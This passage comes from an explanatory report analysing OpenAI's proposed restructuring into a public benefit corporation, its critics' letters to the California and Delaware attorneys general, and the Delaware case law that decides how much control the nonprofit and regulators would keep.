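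No court had applied these duties in a written decision when the signatories wrote their letter. Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's business court, was the first to do so, in *Drakes Landing* on 29 July 2026. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that MPower Financing, a PBC, was running short of cash and accepted a deal that would let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors should have sought the highest price for control. The court held that PBC directors have no such obligation, because they must balance other interests against price. It dismissed the claims under the safe harbour. The shareholders had conceded that the directors who approved the deal were independent, and had complained only about money, not about how the directors balanced all three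 interests.

Hedley and colleagues wrote in the letter's conclusion that the new company would have "legal duties to prioritize shareholder returns", but under the ruling a PBC's directors must only consider those returns, not put them first. The ruling also supports the signatories' larger complaint that PBC law does little to hold a company to its public purpose. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude that boards which inform themselves and have no conflicts should enjoy "significant protection and flexibility". Such a board could therefore choose to give safety a high or a low priority.

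Dorff told Engadget that a PBC can include "very robust" protections for its social purpose, or very few, in its certificate, bylaws and shareholder agreements. OpenAI's December 2024 announcement did not describe any such protections.

### An example: safety staff ask for a delay

Suppose OpenAI is about to release a model when its safety staff find that it gives dangerous help to people who want to make a biological weapon. They ask for three months to fix it. Managers estimate that the delay would cost $2 billion in sales and let a rival release first.

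Under OpenAI's structure in April 2025, the nonprofit's directors would have to decide which choice did more to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. They could consider the $2 billion only so far as it served that goal. They could lawfully refuse the delay if they honestly believed that it would give a reckless competitor the lead, or that the lost sales would otherwise pay for more valuable safety research. Investors' desire for a better return would not be a lawful reason to refuse it.

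If the directors released the model to please investors, the attorney general of either state could sue, but would first have to learn of the staff's warning, which might never leave the company. Showing that the directors had chosen poorly would not be enough in court, because under *Oberly*, judges should not second-guess decisions that are valid on their face. A board that had put mission-based reasons in writing would have a good chance of winning. An attorney general would have a stronger case against a board that repeatedly overruled its safety staff for commercial reasons, since that pattern would be better evidence of a threat to the charity's purpose.

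The directors of a PBC would have to treat the $2 billion as important in itself and weigh it against the mission and the interests of the people the model might endanger. The law would allow them to delay the release, or to go ahead with it so long as they had studied the matter, had no conflict of interest and did not make a decision that no sensible person would approve.

If the directors released the model and it contributed to an attack, the victims could not sue them for striking the wrong balance. The victims might have claims under other laws, such as negligence, but only after the harm. The PBC provisions do not let the attorney general sue over the balance either. If the directors chose the delay, shareholders with 2% of the company could sue them for neglecting the financial cost. Those shareholders would probably lose, as the investors in MPower did, but the directors would know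 that only shareholders could sue them over the balance.

Hedley and colleagues assumed that all such shareholders would want more profit and less public benefit. They overlooked the nonprofit, which would have received a significant stake under OpenAI's plan. With a stake of 2% or more, it could have sued the PBC's directors for neglecting the mission, and the attorneys general could have pressed it to do so. But the directors would have had the same safe harbour as in a suit by any other shareholder, and the nonprofit would have had to act against a company whose share price determined its charitable funding.

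Judges therefore leave directors much freedom under either structure, although the Delaware Supreme Court suggested that judges should look more closely at a charity. In most cases the outcome would depend on who chose the directors and what goal they had to pursue, which is why the signatories cared so much about control. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have kept only as much control as its shares gave it.

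### Competition, China and the need for capital

OpenAI defended its plan mainly by pointing to its competitors. In a court filing against Musk in April 2025, it said every significant rival could offer ordinary shares to investors and employees. Hedley and colleagues accepted that OpenAI's structure put it at a disadvantage, but said its founders had designed it that way. Beating other companies would serve the mission only if humanity would be better off with OpenAI building AGI first.

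They doubted this, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release date and had broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to an AGI safety team. They wrote that OpenAI had also lobbied privately against regulation it supported in public, and had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. In their view, OpenAI differed from its rivals mainly in having a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, and the plan would remove that duty to help OpenAI win.

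This evidence also counts against the existing structure, because all of these things happened while the nonprofit was in charge. The signatories recognised this and argued in a footnote that if OpenAI had broken its commitment, the answer was to enforce the commitment rather than remove it. That is sound in principle, but it requires attorneys general to discover and act on conduct inside a private company, which they had not visibly done during those years.

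OpenAI could also argue that an American company should build AGI before a Chinese one. It had recently told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. Hedley and colleagues answered that OpenAI was not the only leading American laboratory. To preserve the American lead, a nonprofit OpenAI could give its computing power, staff and technology to another American company or to the government, much as under the stop-and-assist commitment. They added that a profit-driven company might even weaken the American position, citing the chipmaker Nvidia, which was lobbying for looser export controls so it could sell more in China.

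The first half of this answer is stronger than the second. The case for an American lead does not support OpenAI in particular, still less a change in who controls it. But merging efforts would be harder than the signatories implied. OpenAI could not order its researchers to work for a competitor, and its investors and suppliers had contracts. The Charter's promise also covers only "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" projects, and OpenAI might say that no rival qualified. The Nvidia example shows that commercial and national interests can conflict, but not that OpenAI would behave the same way.

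The strongest argument on OpenAI's side is that a laboratory without enough money has little influence over how AGI turns out. OpenAI made this case to Bonta on 15 May 2025, in a letter answering the San Francisco Foundation's coalition. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) says that many potential investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds because of its structure, and that those who did invest had set conditions. Google meanwhile planned to spend $75 billion on AI, and Meta as much as $65 billion in a single year. The Charter says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective, because policy work and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient". A nonprofit could keep every safeguard in the April letter and still achieve very little if the company it controlled fell far behind.

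Anyone who accepts the Charter has to take this argument for raising money seriously, but it supports the December plan only if investors would refuse to invest while the nonprofit remained in charge. Hedley and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had never shown this. OpenAI said in its own filings that investors wanted a simpler capital structure and found the profit cap unfamiliar. By the time OpenAI wrote to Bonta, it had announced that the nonprofit would keep control of a PBC with a more conventional share structure, so its directors evidently believed nonprofit control and fundraising were compatible. The need for capital is a much better argument against the profit cap, which the signatories also wanted to keep, because a cap directly reduces what an investor can earn.

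One of the reasons OpenAI had given did concern control. It complained that the board could not directly consider investors' interests. Hedley and colleagues replied that the board could already consider investors whenever doing so helped the mission, but could not favour them at the mission's expense. In a passage quoted by The Decoder's *AI pioneers warn OpenAI's corporate overhaul could betray its original mission*, they said the lower rank of investors' interests is "exactly what cannot change without subverting the mission".

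They were equally unimpressed by the promise of a richer nonprofit. Under the plan, the nonprofit would exchange its right to future profits for shares of similar value, so most of that wealth would not be new. OpenAI had not put a price on the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit also did not need to give up control to make grants. It had given away more than $10 million in its 2020 financial year and about $2.6 million in 2023.

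### The thirteen questions

The signatories asked Bonta and Jennings to put thirteen questions to OpenAI, several of them about the board's reasons. They wanted to know what alternatives the board had considered and why the safeguards that Altman had praised to the Senate in May 2023 had become obstacles by September 2024. They also asked whether the board had formally approved an investment that depended on the restructuring and, if so, what information it had received beforehand.

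Two questions dealt with the directors' personal interests: who was taking part in the decision, and whether any of them would receive shares in the PBC. The answers could have decided a lawsuit. Under *Oberly*, directors who stand to gain from a deal must prove that it is entirely fair to the charity, but if independent directors have approved it, the burden of proof falls on the attorney general. If the directors had conflicts and no independent committee had approved the plan, an attorney general who did nothing would, in the court's words, "effectively ratify it" on the public's behalf.

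The signatories also asked how the PBC would behave, including who would sit on its board, how it would make sure that its AI systems were safe, and whether it would renew the stop-and-assist commitment. They asked who would have any recourse if it acted in ways that clearly harmed humanity. For the balancing duty, the Delaware Code already gave recourse to the PBC's larger shareholders. They also asked whether OpenAI believed that humanity would be in danger if another leading company built AGI first, and why. That question was central to the competition argument, since OpenAI could hardly claim that it had to win without explaining what was wrong with the other companies.

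The signatories also asked whether old and new investors would still have a profit cap and what the nonprofit would receive in return for any change. They requested OpenAI's internal estimates of the profits above the cap. Their remaining questions were who would own AGI and whether Microsoft would have the same rights to it as to OpenAI's other systems.

### What the signatories asked for

They mainly asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring as planned and preserve the safeguards. They wanted a legal duty to put the mission ahead of profit and ahead of winning the race to AGI. They also wanted to keep the profit caps and the stop-and-assist commitment, and to have AGI belong to the nonprofit or a similar body responsible only for using it for humanity's benefit. They argued that directors and other parties with a special interest should be able to enforce the duty alongside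 the attorneys general. In *Oberly*, for example, the siblings whom Fred Kirby had removed as directors went to court first, and the attorney general joined them later.

Hedley and colleagues thought blocking the plan would not be enough, because the existing safeguards had not stopped OpenAI's management from trying to remove them. They asked for changes to the nonprofit's board. A majority of directors should have no direct or indirect financial interest in the business, and any director who had undermined the integrity of the restructuring decision should leave. The board should have its own staff and budget, and enough expertise to recognise when the company was acting against the mission. Managers should regularly report to the board on any activity that might conflict with the mission, and answer directors' questions promptly and in detail.

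These requests address the gap in the release-delay example, in which a warning never reaches the directors or an attorney general, so they cannot act on it. The signatories suggested that the attorneys general supervise the reforms themselves or appoint an independent body to do so, and scrutinize every board decision in the meantime.

*Oberly* gives some support for such changes, because the court said judges have the power and duty to remove a "faithless fiduciary" from a charity. But the court refused the Delaware attorney general's request for new independent directors in that case because it found the disputed deal fair. Bonta or Jennings would probably have had to prove serious misconduct before a judge would reform OpenAI's board. They had a better chance of getting these reforms by negotiation, because OpenAI needed to settle its structure before its investors' deadlines and either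 official could sue to delay the restructuring.

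## May 2025: OpenAI keeps nonprofit control and the authors write again

On 5 May 2025, twelve days after the April letter became public, OpenAI withdrew the most disputed part of its plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business (OpenAI, 2025). Most of the December plan remained. The capped-profit company would still become a PBC with the same mission as the nonprofit, and its investors would hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The nonprofit would become a "big shareholder" in the PBC, and independent financial advisers would have to support its stake.

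In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders and having discussions" with the two attorneys general's offices. He did not name any letter or petition. Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, gave the same account and thanked both offices. Neither office immediately responded to the Associated Press (2025), but Jennings soon told Wired that she would review the new plan. In a statement reprinted in Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), she said she wanted to make sure that the nonprofit "retains appropriate control over the for-profit entity". Microsoft, whose agreement OpenAI also needed, was still negotiating.

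Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's For-Profit Overhaul Is Far From Being a Done Deal* (2025) described OpenAI's announcement as "effectively preserving the way it currently operates". Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, read it much the same way and objected because he thought the existing arrangement had already failed to uphold the mission. Fortune (2025) asked whether the nonprofit would have any meaningful control over the PBC's daily activities.

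Gretchen Krueger, who had signed the April letter, was proud to have helped push for nonprofit control but said the next task was "to make sure that control is real". Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, reprinted her reaction in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*. He found the compromise acceptable in principle, provided that the nonprofit had robust control, received a fair share of the profits and spent it on the mission.

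Mowshowitz also reprinted an analysis by Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. SoftBank had led OpenAI's latest funding round, and press reports had suggested that the money depended on the nonprofit giving up control. Wiblin wrote that, judging by SoftBank's press release, it had asked only for shares in a PBC and an end to the profit caps. That would support the April signatories' suspicion that OpenAI could raise money without removing nonprofit control. Wiblin thought investors might also be content because the new form of control was too weak to trouble them.

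### The letter of 12 May

OpenAI had not explained how the nonprofit would keep control. Michael Dorff, the UCLA law professor who had signed the April letter, described several possibilities in Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. If the nonprofit held most of the ordinary shares, it could elect most of the board "at least for a while", but OpenAI might later issue new shares and dilute the nonprofit's votes. Shares with extra votes would be more stable. He preferred a special class of shares, owned only by the nonprofit, with the right to elect a majority of the directors.

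On 12 May, Dorff, Hedley, Calvin, Whitmer and Vivian Dong wrote to Bonta and Jennings again, in Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2025). Dong, who worked with Whitmer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, was the only one who had not signed in April. They wrote that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" and that it showed the nonprofit's board was open to outside concerns. They also welcomed OpenAI's statement that the mission would stay the same. But they concluded that the plan, as announced, did not resolve any of their main concerns.

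Because OpenAI had published so few details, they assessed what Delaware law would provide if OpenAI added no special terms. They found three gaps:

- The PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the mission.
- The nonprofit would have much less power as a controlling shareholder than it had as the company's manager.
- The attorneys general could reach the business only as far as the nonprofit's own powers extended.

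Hedley was blunter on the Lawfare podcast, in the episode *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025). He doubted that OpenAI had retreated at all. In February the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. Hedley's "cynical, best guess" was that OpenAI had presented this existing idea as a major concession. The February report shows that OpenAI had the idea before the April letter, but not that it had already decided to adopt it. The only plan OpenAI had announced by then would have ended nonprofit control.

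Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University who appeared on the same episode, objected to the letter's method. He said that "defaults don't matter much" in private companies because founders and investors write so many of their own rules. OpenAI's PBC might therefore look very different from the standard one. Hedley accepted that OpenAI could write the mission's priority into the PBC's founding documents, but said he would assume it had no such intention until it committed to doing so. That assumption was reasonable in a letter to two officials who could still demand that commitment.

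### Why new directors might make the same choice

Under the existing structure, the capped-profit company was governed by an operating agreement, a contract which provided that the company's duties to the mission and the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The people running the business therefore had the same first duty as the nonprofit's directors.

The directors of a PBC would only have to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and of people the company affects. The five signatories called this obligation "toothless in practice", and noted that no reported case had enforced a PBC's public benefit since Delaware passed its PBC law more than ten years earlier. *Drakes Landing*, the July 2026 ruling on MPower Financing, did not enforce a company's public benefit either.

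The signatories argued in a footnote that the nonprofit's power to elect the PBC's directors might not resolve this concern. The nonprofit could choose people who care about the mission and replace any who neglect it, but they would have the same legal duty as directors elected by investors. If that duty leads one group of directors to favour profit, it may lead their replacements to do the same.

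Suppose a careful rival is about to build AGI, and the nonprofit's board concludes that the mission requires OpenAI to stop competing and help the rival. The PBC's directors refuse, because stopping would destroy most of the value of the company's shares. The nonprofit dismisses them and elects a new board. Replacing the directors does not change their duty to take shareholders' money into account, so the new board, facing the same losses, may decide that it cannot lawfully agree, even if it expects the nonprofit to dismiss it as well.

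The old structure avoided this problem, because the nonprofit managed the business and could have given the order itself.

The argument is weaker when less money is at stake, because of the safe harbour in PBC law. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that, under the court's reading of this protection in *Drakes Landing*, shareholders who sue a disinterested board must offer facts suggesting either that it failed to inform itself about all three interests or that its decision amounted to waste. Waste is, roughly, a bargain so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would accept it.

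If the nonprofit wanted to delay a new model by three months for safety tests, a new board could almost certainly agree to the delay without breaking the law, so replacing the directors would work. The signatories wrote only that successors "might be required" to make the same choice as the directors they replaced. The ruling, which came more than a year after their letter, suggests that the law would seldom force PBC directors to put profit first.

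Abandoning the race to AGI would be a much harder case. A court might well ask whether directors who gave up nearly all of the shareholders' value had balanced anything. If they helped the rival by selling it control of OpenAI, they would also face a question left open in *Drakes Landing*: whether judges should check that a PBC's board struck a reasonable balance when it sold control. The weakness identified in the footnote is real, because OpenAI's founders wrote the stop-and-assist commitment for this situation.

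The safe harbour also protects directors who choose profit. So under the May plan, the nonprofit could try to find directors who would put the mission first, but they would have no legal obligation to do so.

### What a controlling shareholder can do

The five signatories assumed that the nonprofit would have enough votes to control the PBC's board, and asked how much control over the company those votes would give it. They relied on the Delaware Supreme Court's *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff* (2005), which quotes the law professor Deborah DeMott. DeMott describes shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form". Shareholders can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and approve or reject fundamental transactions such as mergers, but she writes that a majority of the votes "does not in itself place a shareholder in a position of active control".

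The case was a dispute between George Orloff and his cousins, who controlled Weinstein Enterprises, a property company in which he owned shares. Weinstein owned 45.16% of J.W. Mays, a former New York department-store chain that had become a landlord. Orloff wanted to sell most of his Weinstein shares to a competitor of both companies, and asked to see Mays's confidential property records so that the buyer could value the shares. A lower court ordered Weinstein to obtain the records, but a committee of Mays's outside directors refused to hand them over because the disclosure would help a competitor.

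The Delaware Supreme Court sided with Weinstein. It accepted that Weinstein was the controlling shareholder of Mays, but held that this did not let Weinstein make Mays produce its records. Mays's directors owed their duties to the company and all its shareholders, so they did not have to obey the shareholder that had elected them. The court again quoted DeMott, who wrote that a parent company that has elected directors "does not have a right thereafter to interfere".

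This distinction affects the oversight of AI models. As manager, the nonprofit had authority over everything the business did, including the power to fire executives, Tong reported for Reuters in *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan*. As a shareholder, it would have no standing right to direct daily operations. If the PBC's managers were about to release a dangerous model, the nonprofit might find out too late, and even a prompt vote to replace the board could take longer than the release. Mowshowitz also thought that being able to win a shareholder vote would "mean little" in such a dispute.

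The signatories' quotation leaves out DeMott's qualification, two sentences later, that shareholders still have latent power because they may be able to remove directors and can always replace them when their terms end. Directors who know this have a strong reason to listen to a controlling shareholder. *Weinstein* concerned a statute on access to company records, and Mays was a separate listed company with independent directors. The case supports the claim that the nonprofit would lose direct control, but it does not show that it would be powerless.

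Another part of the opinion would have helped the signatories. Under Delaware law, a controlling shareholder can owe fiduciary duties to the company's other shareholders. If the nonprofit used its votes to make the PBC sacrifice profit for the mission, investors might sue the nonprofit as well as the PBC's directors. The nonprofit could therefore face lawsuits for putting the mission first, even though its articles would require it to do so.

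The letter cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors. Without that power, the nonprofit would have to wait for directors to resign or their terms to end.

### What the attorneys general could still enforce

Bonta and Jennings had authority over the whole business only because the nonprofit managed it. Under the May plan, they could still have sued the nonprofit's directors, but only over how the directors used the nonprofit's powers as a shareholder. They could have pressed the nonprofit to vote against a PBC board that ignored the mission, but this would have helped only if the nonprofit's votes could change the PBC's conduct. The signatories argued that the attorneys general would have had no direct authority over that board's decision to put profit first, unless someone had committed a crime.

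Weiss thought people attached too much importance to formal powers. He said OpenAI depended so heavily on Altman and on money from investors that both would have a good deal of control whatever its governing documents provided. The board had learned this in November 2023. Axios similarly wrote that under the May plan the nonprofit's board could in theory dismiss Altman again, but that this was very unlikely because he had much more influence over its current members.

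Weiss was right that the old structure was weaker in practice than on paper. But an attorney general can ask a court to enforce a legal duty, and has no comparable way to challenge informal influence. If investors and the chief executive already had great informal power, formal duties would be one of the few ways to limit it.

### The remedy

The signatories asked Bonta and Jennings to require two changes. The first was to put the mission's priority into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. Directors and officers would owe their primary fiduciary duty to the mission and the Charter, and every other interest, including that of shareholders, would rank below that duty. The signatories wanted the wording to be at least as detailed and as favourable to the mission as that of the old operating agreement.

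This would deal with the problem of successor directors. In the example of the careful rival, a new board would have a legal reason to stop competing, and investors would have bought their shares knowing that the board might do so.

The second change was to make this duty enforceable, in one of two ways. OpenAI could sign a contract giving the nonprofit at least the powers it had under the operating agreement, above all the power to fire the PBC's directors and executives. The contract would have to protect these powers from later amendment or dilution. The signatories also repeated their April requests for a board with the independence, staff and information to use its powers. Alternatively, the PBC's certificate could set up a separate enforcement regime at least as independent and robust as the existing oversight by the attorneys general.

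The first option was easier to specify and check because it would restore a chain of responsibility that already existed. The signatories did not explain who would run the alternative regime, what it could order or who would pay for it. Part of such a regime could be based on the Delaware Code, which requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. A PBC's certificate of incorporation can also require it to publish the report and obtain certification from an outside body. These measures would expose some failures but would not give anyone the power to correct them.

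Giving the mission absolute priority also raises a legal difficulty. The signatories noted that Delaware law lets a company put almost any rule about its management into its certificate, as long as the rule does not conflict with state law. But state law requires the directors of a PBC to balance three interests, and a clause that gave shareholders' interests no weight might conflict with that. Since the statute does not fix the weights, a safer clause would tell directors to consider all three interests and favour the mission whenever they conflict. The letter does not discuss this difficulty. OpenAI eventually accepted the mission's priority only for decisions about safety and security, as Not for Private Gain recorded that November.

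### Profit caps and ownership of AGI

The letter updates the April table of six safeguards. The new plan affected the first three, but it brought the signatories closer to what they wanted only on the first two.

| Safeguard | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the mission | No | No, unless OpenAI adds special terms |
| Leaders have a duty to the mission that attorneys general can enforce | No | No, unless OpenAI adds special terms |
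| Investors' profits have a cap | Reportedly not | No |
| Most directors are independent | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Not by default | Not by default |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Unknown | Unknown |

The signatories chose not to argue about the profit caps or the ownership of AGI in this letter. They wrote that abandoning these safeguards could transfer extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors, but that a legally enforceable duty to the mission was of "singular importance". This order of priorities makes sense because even if the PBC owned AGI, directors who had to put the mission first would still have to use it for humanity's benefit. Focusing on the duty also left OpenAI room to satisfy its investors, and the signatories ended the letter by suggesting that OpenAI could simplify its capital structure while protecting the mission.

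The caps were still worth a great deal to the nonprofit. Suppose, with invented figures, that investors' caps total $400 billion and the nonprofit trades its right to everything above them for 20% of the shares. If the company earns $200 billion for its owners, the nonprofit would get nothing under the caps and $40 billion from the shares. At $500 billion, it would get $100 billion either way. At $5 trillion, it would get $4.6 trillion under the caps but only $1 trillion from the shares. The nonprofit would therefore gain from the trade if OpenAI became an ordinary success, but lose an enormous sum if AGI proved as valuable as OpenAI had predicted.

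Altman justified ending the caps by saying they made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not with many strong companies in the field. Mowshowitz replied that a cap is useful as long as a few companies can each make very large profits. He added that if competition prevented that, the cap would not harm investors because they would never reach it. Hedley argued similarly on the podcast that investors would hardly object to a cap they thought irrelevant.

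Hedley also asked why investors would want the change if the nonprofit expected to be richer after it. He thought investors could gain only at the public's expense. Weiss disagreed, arguing that simpler shares might help OpenAI attract more money and better staff, making the whole company more valuable and benefiting both sides. That is possible, but whether the nonprofit would gain depended on the size of its stake, which OpenAI had not announced.

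### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the "nonprofit would continue to have control over the PBC, full stop," and that any suggestion otherwise was inaccurate, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's for-profit plan switch isn't enough, opponents say* (2025). But the signatories had assumed that the nonprofit would have voting control, and had asked what the nonprofit could do with it. OpenAI partly answered this question in its 15 May letter to Bonta. According to the forum article *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the nonprofit would be able to fire the PBC's directors but would lose its day-to-day control of the business.

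## Summer 2025: OpenAI's legal defence and the public letter with seven questions

OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta on 15 May 2025, three days after Hedley and his co-authors sent their second letter, to answer a separate petition from the San Francisco Foundation's coalition. On 9 April, the coalition had asked Bonta to halt the restructuring, value the nonprofit's assets and transfer them to an independent charity. Ann O'Leary of the law firm Jenner & Block and William Savitt of Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz signed the 13-page reply, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). It does not mention *Not for Private Gain*, but much of it also bears on that campaign's April letter, because both campaigns were about who controlled OpenAI and who profited from it.

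The reply became public because Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, forwarded it to Garrison Lovely, who reported on it the same week in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

### OpenAI's case to Bonta

O'Leary and Savitt mainly argued that the coalition had attacked a plan OpenAI was not pursuing. The nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC, so in their view there would be no sale and no "conversion". They objected in particular to the coalition's statement that OpenAI proposed to end all nonprofit control over its core work. Lovely pointed out that this had been OpenAI's publicly understood plan on 9 April and that OpenAI changed it only on 5 May, so the petitioners had described the old plan accurately.

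The coalition had also accused OpenAI of failing to protect assets it held in charitable trust. The two lawyers accepted, for the sake of argument, that such a trust existed and covered everything the nonprofit owned. They wrote that the nonprofit's main asset was its financial interest in the capped-profit company. In 2019 the nonprofit had transferred certain assets to that company in return for a capped stake, in addition to its right to all profits above everyone's caps. Its board obtained an independent valuation to set a fair price. A charity loses nothing by exchanging one asset for another of equal value, and the nonprofit still held both interests.

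They argued that the California cases cited in the petition were quite different. In *People v. Orange County Charitable Services* (1999), telemarketers had raised money for charities under false pretences. In *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967) and a 1953 case about a Los Angeles pioneers' society, nonprofits had allegedly handed their assets to their own members.

This is a good answer to the claim that somebody had taken the charity's property, provided that the 2019 exchange was fair. OpenAI gave no figure for the valuation, so readers cannot check. The argument works less well for the restructuring, because the nonprofit was about to trade its interests in the capped-profit company for shares in the PBC, and that trade needed a fair price whether or not control changed hands. Yet O'Leary and Savitt dismissed the coalition's request for a valuation, saying that the coalition had assumed a change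 of control and relied on a "sham bid", Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit in February. OpenAI had said on 5 May that independent advisers would have to support the nonprofit's stake, but that left open who should do the valuation and whether the public would see the result.

The lawyers also rejected the comparison with California's health insurers and hospitals of the 1990s. They wrote that those organisations had converted to for-profit companies, and that the state had relied on laws about health facilities that do not apply to OpenAI. The comparison may be closer than they suggested, because Blue Cross of California, like OpenAI in 2019, began by moving assets into a for-profit subsidiary.

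The coalition claimed that the nonprofit was violating the terms of its tax exemption. American charities pay no income tax on their charitable work, provided they do not run it for the private benefit of insiders. O'Leary and Savitt replied that employees and investors may earn money from work that serves a charity's purpose, as long as the charity stays in control. Their example was the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the for-profit maker of the Firefox browser. That company has made deals with Google and Yahoo. Mozilla is good evidence that a charity may own a profitable business, but the foundation owns all of the company, so no outside investors share the profits. The lawyers added that tax status was a matter for the Internal Revenue Service, as Bonta's office had said in April when it turned down Musk's request to sue in the state's name.

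They also argued that if OpenAI had broken no law, there was nothing to remedy. They had a strong case against transferring the nonprofit's assets to other charities, because a court would be very unlikely to order that without first finding a serious breach. They did not address the harder questions of how far Bonta's authority extended and whether California or Delaware law applied, because they saw no use in arguing about them while OpenAI was cooperating with both offices.

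OpenAI argued that the new structure would serve the mission. O'Leary and Savitt cited the need for capital and warned that AGI might otherwise end up with a few companies that had no charitable purpose. They said the nonprofit would have more money to give away, and listed existing projects such as a $50 million research programme with 15 institutions. They described the nonprofit's board as stronger than before Altman's dismissal in November 2023. It had since added independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and a committee on mission and strategy.

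A former employee who had signed the 2023 staff letter supporting Altman disputed this, telling Lovely that the current board was "packed with a supermajority of Sam loyalists". The former employee also contradicted the lawyers' claim that there was "zero support" for the idea that staff had backed Altman for money, recalling that people "had millions of dollars on the line". One anonymous account cannot establish what hundreds of employees were thinking, but they did stand to lose a share sale.

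O'Leary and Savitt quoted the twelve former employees who had tried to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. The former employees had called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard" to explain why the nonprofit must not give it up, but the lawyers used the phrase to argue that the 2019 structure had served the mission.

### What OpenAI disclosed in May, and what it left open

According to the reply, the nonprofit would have the "sole power to appoint PBC directors" and could remove them at any time, for any reason. Significant decisions, including any change to the mission and any sale or change of control, would also require its consent.

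This settled whether the nonprofit could dismiss directors, which Bloomberg had reported as undecided. It also partly met the request Hedley and his co-authors had made three days earlier. They had also wanted the nonprofit to be able to fire the PBC's executives, but O'Leary and Savitt promised nothing about executives and did not mention consent over products. Under the terms O'Leary and Savitt described, the nonprofit could have vetoed a merger with Microsoft, but it would have had to persuade or replace the PBC's directors to stop the release of a dangerous model.

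Whitmer told Lovely that he welcomed the power to hire and fire directors but called it "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit had at the time. He also objected that enforcement of the mission would pass from the attorneys general to "self interested shareholders".

O'Leary and Savitt wrote that the PBC would operate under the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today". They then listed the three interests that a PBC's directors must balance, including those of shareholders. Elsewhere in the document, they wrote that investors in the existing company had put in money "with profit always subordinated to the social mission". These statements conflict because, if profit had always ranked below the mission, having to balance the two would change the directors' job.

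OpenAI also wrote that the nonprofit would have access to the PBC's "intellectual property and technology". Lovely took this to mean that the nonprofit would no longer own or control the technology and would have only a licence, much like OpenAI's commercial partners. That is the natural reading, although the lawyers did not say what rights the access included. The nonprofit had already moved assets into the business in 2019, so it may have owned little of the existing technology directly. Its greater loss would be future technology, because under the old structure AGI was to belong to the nonprofit.

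The lawyers said that many investors had declined to join recent funding rounds, which Lovely thought contradicted earlier reporting. Bloomberg had described the October 2024 round as "oversubscribed", meaning investors offered more money than OpenAI was seeking. Both accounts could be true, since a round can be oversubscribed even after some investors refuse. SoftBank's response to the May announcement is more telling. It had the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed, but its finance chief told investors after the announcement that "nothing has really changed". This supports Rob Wiblin's view that SoftBank had not insisted on ending nonprofit control.

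The lawyers wrote that other details "remain to be determined". They called the nonprofit's stake "substantial" but did not give its size. They promised that most of the nonprofit's directors would be independent but made no such promise about the PBC's directors. They did not say whether the PBC's certificate would give the mission priority, who would own AGI, or whether the stop-and-assist commitment would continue.

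O'Leary and Savitt mentioned Musk nearly twenty times, by Lovely's count, and wrote that the coalition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". Aguilar complained that OpenAI was sending coalition members friendly emails proposing a partnership while implying that the coalition worked with Musk. Not for Private Gain's organisers responded that none of their signatories worked for a competitor and that they had received no money from one.

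### The open letter of 4 August

In June, Dorff and Whitmer wrote that OpenAI "must commit to more than what it has disclosed so far". By August, OpenAI had still not published the terms of the restructuring. On 4 August 2025 its critics, who had previously addressed only the attorneys general, published an open letter to OpenAI with seven questions.

According to a press release from Encode (2025), the letter's three organisers were *Not for Private Gain*'s lead authors, the watchdog group The Midas Project, and EyesOnOpenAI. EyesOnOpenAI was the new name of the California coalition, which by then had more than 60 member organisations. The coalition and the lead authors had asked for different remedies in April, but they lacked the same facts, so they could jointly ask for disclosure.

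The organisers had reason to want those facts in public. Everyone is a beneficiary of the nonprofit's mission, but beneficiaries cannot go to court over it, and Bonta and Jennings were talking to OpenAI in private. Al-Sibai's *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind* quotes the signatories calling themselves "legal beneficiaries of your charitable mission" and complaining that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom". The description fits the nonprofit's legal position, because its board had to negotiate on behalf of humanity over a business it also ran, and the investors in that business had made funding conditional on the outcome.

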